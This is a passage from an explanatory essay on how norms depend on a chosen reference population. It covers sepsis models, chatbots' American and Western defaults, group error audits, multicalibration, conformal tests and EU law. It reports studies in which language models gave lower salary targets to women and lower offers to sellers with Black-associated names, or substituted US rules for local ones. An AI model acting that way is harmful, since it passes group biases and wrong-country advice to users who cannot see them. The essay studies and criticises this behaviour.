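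Wong and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because nobody tested the second version without it and that version also uses a different type of model. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

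Local records also omit cases that local staff missed. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counted as not having it. A model tuned to such records learns to miss the same patients, just as a tax model learns to miss errors that no auditor looked for.

Small hospitals also have few cases to learn from. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases in about a year, so a hospital a twentieth of its size would record about 90. Such a hospital would do better to shrink its own model towards one fitted to many hospitals.

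## What does a language model treat as normal when no population is named?

A small hospital that uses a pooled sepsis model can at least find out which hospitals are in the pool. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a resting pulse of 48 is normal has named no group, and the chatbot will probably answer anyway. The right answer depends on whose pulse it is, as these invented figures show.

| Reference population | Mean pulse | Standard deviation | z-score of 48 |
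|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 70 | 10 | −2.2 |
| Adults on a drug that slows the heart | 60 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Endurance athletes | 52 | 6 | −0.7 |
| One-year-olds | 120 | 12 | −6.0 |
| The same person's readings last year | 74 | 4 | −6.5 |

With a cut-off of two standard deviations, a pulse of 48 is slightly low for an adult, ordinary for a long-distance cyclist and an emergency in a baby. If the cyclist's pulse averaged 74 last year, the drop needs explaining even though 48 is common among cyclists.

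A language model draws its answer not from a reference table but from its training text, the later training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant, and clues in the question. Each of these sources can bring in a reference population that nobody chose.

### Whose lives the training text describes

People who write a lot online in English supply much of the training text. Wang and Suresh (2026) note in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that only about 8 per cent of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English. Within English, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces a preference for American English from the training data through to the output. Asking for British English reduced the preference but did not always remove it.

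The best-known test of whose attitudes a model reproduces is *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on politics, religion, trust and family. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the greater the distance, the less similar people's answers were to GPT's (a correlation of −0.70).

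Atari and colleagues also asked GPT 1,100 times how "an average person" might complete sentences beginning "I am". The lists leaned towards personal traits, which is how people in rich Western countries tend to describe themselves, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. "American" is only the nearest label, because on some dimensions GPT's answers were unlike those of people in any country.

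Newer studies find a similar lean. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of cultural values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one multilingual model's moral judgements matched survey data best in rich Western countries. The default also varies between models. According to the investor Tunguz, The Economist gave the survey to 25 leading models, and most favoured self-expression over collective needs but differed widely from one another.

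The "typical person" answers also varied much less than real people's answers. As in the invented blood test, a norm with too little spread causes normal cases to be flagged as abnormal, even if its average is right.

### The language of the question

Some questions have a definite answer in each country, so researchers can see which country a model has answered for. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 of them, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and put them to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a place. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, although it would have been right only 26 per cent of the time. (Some answers coincide. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too.)

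In 17.5 per cent of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 6.5 per cent, the American answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution. Among countries that share a language, answers tended to favour the larger ones. Answers in Spanish, for example, favoured Mexico, Spain and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia.

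Training a raw text predictor to be a helpful assistant made it give the American answer more often in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. The assistants also listed more answers per question, so they represented the countries that share a language more evenly. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that this training rewards variety, and that the extra answer is usually the American one.

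Wang and Suresh tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 60 topics such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They submitted each topic in English and in Chinese, and a bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it used. The table shows the results when the researchers added no instructions.

| Models and language | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries | No particular country |
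|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29% | under 1% | 35% | 35% |
| American models, Chinese | 1% | 43% | 8% | 49% |
| Chinese models, English | 16% | 8% | 61% | 13% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1% | 62% | 19% | 18% |

The language of the question mattered more than the country of the developer. Someone in Canada who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may therefore get China's rules. American rules were almost never the main ones in answers to Chinese questions. This seems to conflict with Mor-Lan and colleagues' result, but Mor-Lan's team counted any mention of the American answer, even in a list, while Wang and Suresh recorded the main country.

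Many of these answers were cautious, but most of the caution disappeared when Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer. Under that instruction, 74.5 per cent of the answers to English questions used US rules and 53.3 per cent of the answers to Chinese questions used Chinese rules. A company that wants its chatbot to be brief may give it a similar instruction.

There is less evidence on whether models ask which group the user means. Wang and Suresh's labels don't distinguish answers that asked which country the user meant from other answers. *LUCid* (2026) reports that models with no information about the user mostly gave American or Western answers to location-dependent questions, and did not point out the ambiguity or ask about it.

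### The common amount or the ideal one

A default answer can also blend two meanings of "normal", the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of a normal amount tends to lie between the two. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 similar questions about 36 everyday quantities, requesting the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for each. For daily hours of television, the answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. The first number that came to mind was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 quantities.

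That count is weak evidence, because 28 of the 36 spontaneous numbers were between 2 and 5 whatever the question. For example, GPT-4 put average daily calories at 2,400, but its spontaneous figure was 3.7. The ideal amount of most of these things, such as lies or parking tickets, is zero, so a small number usually falls on the ideal side. A program that answered 3 to every question would have landed on the ideal side for 26 of the 36.

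A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45. In one version, longer hours earned better grades and the prompt described the hobby as healthy. In another, shorter hours earned better grades. The number of hours GPT-4 gave spontaneously moved towards whichever hours earned better grades, while its estimate of the average stayed close to the true one. The hours came from the same distribution in both versions, so the grades and descriptions must have caused the shift.

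The team later extended the work to 500 quantities and 15 models, and *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) reports that the pull towards the ideal grew with model size and assistant training. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and chose recovery times shorter than average more often than chance would explain. By that standard, patients who recovered at the average speed would look slow. None of these experiments simply asked "Is this normal?", so it is uncertain how far the effect carries over to that question. Still, the glubbing result suggests that a user who wants the common figure should ask for the average.

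### A name in the question

A user who mentions a person's name may narrow the reference population without meaning to. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 questions such as what to offer for a bicycle, and changed only the seller's name. They used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women. They ran each of 42 prompts 100 times per name, for a total of 168,000 responses. The table gives the average offer for the bicycle.

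| Information in the prompt | White men's names | White women's names | Black men's names | Black women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's name only | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| Name, make, model and year | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| All of these and a $500 valuation | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |

When GPT-4 had only a name to go on, its price depended mostly on the name. A valuation gave it a better basis, and the gap between names almost vanished. But more detail didn't always narrow the gap. Without a description of the house for sale, average offers to Black and white sellers were about the same. When GPT-4 was given the house's size and location but no valuation, its offers averaged $275,710 for Black sellers and $302,528 for white ones. In some answers, GPT-4 said it had assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood, so the name had affected which sales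 it used for comparison.

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four such models for a salary target for job candidates who differed only in first name and pronoun. Across 80,000 queries, every model recommended more for men, with an average gap ranging from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and company shares higher for men. All the names were stereotypically white, so the experiment did not test the effect of race.

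Other wording in the prompt also affects a model's answers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of matched résumés, the gap between men's and women's estimated salaries was usually wider when the model was instructed to focus on the name. Having the model answer as a senior HR expert raised the average estimate by 7.2 per cent for a Llama model and lowered it by 9.4 per cent for a Mistral one.

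One defence of these gaps is that if women in a job earn less on average, a lower figure for a woman accurately describes what is common. Born and colleagues discuss a similar defence of the advice on leave and flexible hours. They answer that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. The defence is weaker still for a salary target, because a candidate wants to know what the job is worth, and a target based on underpaid women would pass their underpayment on to her.

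Salinas and colleagues allow that some differences might be justifiable. For example, cautious investment advice may suit groups with less wealth. But they argue that somebody should make that choice deliberately, after weighing its drawbacks. At present the user can't see that a choice exists, because a woman who receives a salary target doesn't see the one a man would have received.

### Ask first, or answer and say for whom?

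Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when the rules depend on it, or state at the start which country the answer covers. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't know the local terms.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a government fee, and its default country is right for 80 of them. Asking everyone where they live takes 100 extra messages. If the chatbot instead answers for the default country and says so, perhaps 15 of the other 20 notice and write again, while 5 leave with the wrong fee. Asking first takes 85 more messages and prevents 5 wrong answers, which is 17 messages per wrong answer prevented. If the default is right for only 20 people and the same share of the rest notice, 60 write again and 20 leave with the wrong fee, so asking first takes 2 more messages per wrong answer prevented.

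A stated default is therefore better when most users belong to one group and a mistake is easy to fix, while asking is better when users are divided or a mistake is dangerous. The people the default doesn't fit may be the least likely to notice. A recent immigrant may not recognise that an answer describes another country's system, and in that case there is more reason to ask than the example suggests.

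A chatbot asked about a pulse of 48 can say that it is slightly low for a resting adult, common in endurance athletes and an emergency in a baby, and then ask the person's age, usual pulse and medicines. Listing groups works here because a few groups cover most of the risk. For a fee that differs in every country, the list would be long, and Mor-Lan and colleagues' results suggest that it would often include the United States even if the user had no connection with it.

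To suggest a salary, a chatbot needs the job, the city, the year and the candidate's experience, and it should ask for any that are missing. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), another test of salary advice, fixed the city as Denver and the year as 2024 to get more stable and representative answers. A chatbot that has these facts should ignore the candidate's name, which adds nothing that should change the figure.

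## How can a reference population be tested and chosen?

A chatbot user who suspects that a salary target describes the wrong group has only the answer to go on. An institution that judges thousands of people also has their results, so it can check whether its norm fits each group and correct it where it doesn't.

### Counting errors group by group

The easiest thing to count is how often the norm flags each group, but groups with equal flag rates can have different error rates. In an invented example, a tax office flags 10 per cent of bakers' returns and 10 per cent of florists' returns. It audits every flagged return and a random 100 unflagged returns from each trade.

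| | Bakers | Florists |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 2,000 | 500 |
| Flagged, and wrong | 120 | 10 |
| Flagged, but correct | 80 | 40 |
| Errors in 100 random audits of unflagged returns | 5 | 2 |
| Estimated missed cases | 90 | 9 |
| Share of correct returns flagged | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of wrong returns missed | 43% | 47% |

The office flags honest florists almost twice as often as honest bakers. It needs the random audits to fill in the last two rows, because otherwise it couldn't estimate how many unflagged returns were wrong. Even 100 audits give only a rough estimate, since five errors in 100 are compatible with anything from about 30 to 200 missed cases among the bakers.

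Residuals can reveal a mismatch with fewer cases than flag counts can, because every case contributes to the average. Suppose auditors have confirmed 25 florists' returns as correct, and their cost ratios average 5 points above the norm with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 2 points, so a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. A mismatch of that size adds less than one false flag among 25 firms, so counting flags would hardly help. The office should also compare the spread of the residuals. Residuals from unchecked returns show only whether the norm fits what florists declare.

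An office that checks 100 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about five false alarms even if its norm fits them all. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends a correction that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. The office ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest, where the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the norm fitted. To keep false alarms to about 10 per cent of the groups it reports, an office with 20 groups compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on in steps of 0.005. It then reports every group down to the last one that passes. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045 and the rest are above 0.1, it reports three groups. With a plain 5 per cent cut-off, it would report five. The correction also makes real mismatches in small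 groups harder to detect, because small groups rarely produce tiny p-values.

Unequal error rates don't prove that a norm is wrong. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20 per cent in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as they could be. But if the forecaster issues a warning whenever the chance is above half, the first city gets false warnings on both of its dry days and the second gets none on its eight. The gap between bakers and florists could likewise exist partly because one trade makes more errors. The office therefore also needs to check calibration within each trade.

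### Correcting many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended that check to many overlapping groups in a method they named multicalibration:

1. List the groups, such as women, people under 30 and country drivers. One person can belong to several.
2. Draw people at random and record their scores and what happened to them.
3. Within each group, take the people with about the same score and compare it with the share who had the outcome.
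4. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, move those people's scores by the gap.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no large gap remains.

Suppose an insurer gives each of 1,000 customers a 10 per cent chance of making a claim, and 100 of them claim, so the score is right overall. The insurer lists four groups (couriers, everyone else, town and country) and tolerates a gap of up to two percentage points between the predicted and actual claim rates in each.

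| Customers | Number | Claims | First score | Corrected by job | Then corrected by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers, town | 300 | 60 | 10% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Couriers, country | 100 | 10 | 10% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Others, town | 300 | 24 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Others, country | 300 | 6 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Country couriers were not on the list, but the procedure still found them because it checked country customers separately at each score. It would not find couriers who work at night unless the insurer listed night drivers or something closely related.

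As when two models were reconciled, the corrections must end because each one lowers the mean squared error, which can't fall below zero. In the example, the error falls from 0.0900 to 0.0863 and then to 0.0850. If every correction covers at least 1 per cent of people and closes a gap of at least five points, each lowers the error by at least 0.000025, so a model that starts at 0.09 needs at most 3,600 corrections. To guarantee such a minimum, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skip slices of a group that are too small to matter. They also prove that the corrections reduce accuracy by very little at most, and that any large change to a model's scores makes them more accurate.

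Sample size is a tighter constraint. Estimating a claim rate near 10 per cent to within two percentage points takes about 860 people. To get that many from a group that makes up 1 per cent of customers, the insurer needs a random sample of about 86,000, and more if the group's scores are spread out. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formula, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups takes little extra data. But halving the tolerance multiplies the sample by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8.

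That formula gives a sufficient sample, not the smallest possible one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the error takes about eight times as much data if the list of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. With a short, fixed list, the factor is also about four, because an analyst can split people into cells whose members all belong to the same groups and use each cell's own rate. However, ten groups can produce 1,024 such cells. The error measure in these results weights each group by its size, so a large error in a small group counts for little.

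Many practitioners can't say in advance which groups to list. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) lets them name features instead, such as age and country. Boosted trees then search those features for regions where the scores are off, until another round no longer helps on held-out cases. Meta uses it on hundreds of models, and in live tests it beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27. The tests measured overall performance, so they don't show that every small group gained. Groups found by a model can expose unsuspected poor results, but *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) acknowledges that they are harder to interpret than named ones.

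The correction step also uses up data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which, on some tasks, ordinary calibration gave better results across groups than holding cases back for a separate correction. Multicalibration treats recorded outcomes as true, so it can't correct errors that auditors never looked for.

### Ranking a case against its own group

Many anomaly detectors have no outcomes to learn from, only a set of cases that somebody has checked and found normal. A conformal test lets the user of such a detector choose the rate of false flags in advance. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The user trains the detector on some of the normal cases, scores the rest, which serve as reference cases, and then scores the new case:

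p = (reference cases at least as extreme as the new one + 1) / (reference cases + 1)

The user flags the new case if p is at or below the tolerated rate. If the new case is ordinary, it is equally likely to hold any rank when ranked together with the reference cases, so it falls in the most extreme 5 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time. This limit on false flags holds for any detector, but a poor one catches few real anomalies.

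The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference cases. A 5 per cent flag rate therefore needs at least 19 reference cases, and a 1 per cent rate at least 99. With only the five ordinary petrol stations in the earlier file, the smallest possible p is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, so an auditor could not flag the station at 94 at either rate.

The guaranteed error rate is an average over everybody. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that a method can be wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women and still have a 5 per cent error rate overall. Comparing each new case only with reference cases from its own group gives every group the guaranteed rate. But each group then needs its own reference cases, at least 19 for a 5 per cent rate or 99 for a 1 per cent rate, so covering 40 trades at 1 per cent takes 3,960 checked firms.

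The false-flag rate is also an average over all the reference sets the user might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a user who draws an unlucky set can get too many false flags for as long as that set is in use. If many laboratories each used 19 healthy people and a 5 per cent rate, about one in seven would flag more than 10 per cent of healthy patients. With 99 people each, about one in 40 would. A laboratory that wants 95 per cent confidence that its own rate is at most 5 per cent can use 59 people and flag only results more extreme than all of theirs. It will then flag 1.7 per cent of healthy patients on average, but it will miss more sick ones.

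The reference cases must be normal, so tax returns from cafés that mostly under-report their income can't be used. They must also come from the same source as the new case. If a clinic replaces its scanner or costs rise across a trade, the old reference cases no longer support the guarantee.

Testing many cases can also produce mostly false flags. If an office tests 10,000 returns, of which 100 are wrong, and the test flags 5 per cent of correct returns, it will flag about 495 correct ones. Even if it also catches 80 of the wrong ones, 86 per cent of its flags will be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction works here too. When Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it on Space Shuttle data with a target of 20 per cent false flags, 18 per cent were false and the test caught 99 per cent of the anomalies. But to flag 100 of its 10,000 returns with that target, the office needs p-values of 0.002 or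 less, which require at least 499 reference cases, or 499 per trade if it compares each return with others in its own trade. The target also covers all the flags together, so the 20 false ones could still all fall on one trade.

### Why nobody can promise accuracy for each person

Smaller groups make a guarantee of accuracy more specific to the individual, but no method can guarantee accuracy for each person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges are right for 95 per cent of patients. If patients under 25 make up 5 per cent of the total, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else.

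Vovk proved that a method that promises 95 per cent accuracy for each possible patient, without assumptions about the data, must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. A file with an exact weight and a dozen test results matches nobody else's, so the data can't rule out that patients exactly like this one respond differently from patients who are merely similar. A useful guarantee is still possible for a description that many people share exactly, such as a sex or a trade.

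Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee, that the ranges would be wrong for no more than 5 per cent of any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method is to make the ranges wide enough to be wrong for only 0.5 per cent of all patients. Even if all the errors fall in one tenth of the population, they then affect only 5 per cent of it. For bell-shaped data, this widens the ranges from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations either side of the prediction. Covering every group above 1 per cent of the population takes 3.48 standard deviations and at least 1,999 reference cases. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this one.

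A practitioner can limit the guarantee to a list of groups, or to patients who resemble the one being treated. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) does the second, adapting to the region around each new case instead of using fixed group boundaries. Both options still require someone to choose a reference population. The alternative is to make assumptions, as shrinkage does when it treats tiny groups as similar to the rest.

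### Choices that the data leave open

An institution can use a protected trait, such as race or sex, to test a norm without using it to set one. The case for testing is stronger, because a laboratory can't discover that its range flags 17 per cent of a group's healthy members unless it knows who belongs to the group.

Separate norms are generally harder to defend than a shared one, but sometimes they are plainly better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company would mislead Ashkenazi customers if it lowered their predicted risk to match everyone else's, or if it looked only at their ancestry, so it should also predict accurately within the group. In other cases separate norms are harder to justify. They cost the American football players compensation, and the lung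 formulas may treat the effects of polluted air as healthy. An institution can often avoid the dispute by measuring the cause directly, as the Duffy blood test does for low neutrophil counts. Where it can't, it can look at later illness and deaths, as researchers did for lung function.

Another choice is whether to compare people with others as they are or as they should be. If past discrimination has lowered a group's wages, an accurate forecast of loan repayments may be lower for its members, and multicalibration will preserve the difference. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may then be justified, but treat it as a separate step. Keeping the steps separate seems right, for the same reason statisticians wanted to separate a hospital's estimated death rate from the standard for judging it. A lender that keeps its forecast accurate and openly changes the rule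 for approving loans can see what the change costs. If it adjusts the forecast instead, it no longer has an accurate estimate of its risk.

The acceptable rate of false flags depends on what each error costs. If a false flag costs $500 and a missed case costs $4,500, flagging is worthwhile when the chance that something is wrong exceeds 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 10 per cent. If $400 of the cost of a false flag falls on the shopkeeper and only $100 on the tax office, an office that counts only its own costs will start flagging at 2.2 per cent.

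Somebody also has to prove that the comparison does or doesn't fit, and when data are scarce, whoever has that burden usually loses. Suppose 30 healthy members of a small group take the invented blood test. If critics must show that the range flags more than 5 per cent of the group, at least five of the 30 must be flagged. A range that flags 17 per cent of the group would go undetected about four times in ten. If the laboratory must instead show that the range flags fewer than 10 per cent, none of the 30 can be flagged, and a range that fits perfectly would fail 79 per cent of the time.

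It makes more sense for the institution to carry the burden, because it chose the group, holds the records and can collect more. Huang and Hooker placed the burden there when they tested Illinois insurers. The person being judged can still be asked for facts that only they know, such as that their shoe shop sells designer shoes. Italy's highest court divided the burden in a similar way in its ruling on the Sector Studies.

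### What the law requires in 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating reference populations directly. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system will judge. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used. A provider that trained a credit model on city borrowers and sold it to rural lenders would have trouble meeting that requirement.

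The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the wording on the setting of use but delayed the duty, partly because the technical standards were late. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and education (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Until the standards are finished, providers have no agreed measure of how closely data must match a setting. Older fields already have such numbers, such as the 120 healthy people a laboratory needs for each reference range.

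The July amendment also lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record their reasons and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias in any case. The article creates no obligation for anyone else to do so, so a car insurer may choose whether to test its prices by ethnicity.

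People who want to contest a decision rely mostly on other rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally bars fully automated decisions with serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused a loan to the specific reasons.

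These rights make it easier for people to dispute the facts about themselves than the choice of group used to set the norm. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't satisfy the GDPR by handing over a complex formula, and suggested that it might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A borrower could learn from such an explanation that a higher income would have been enough to get the loan, without learning which past borrowers were used to set the norm.
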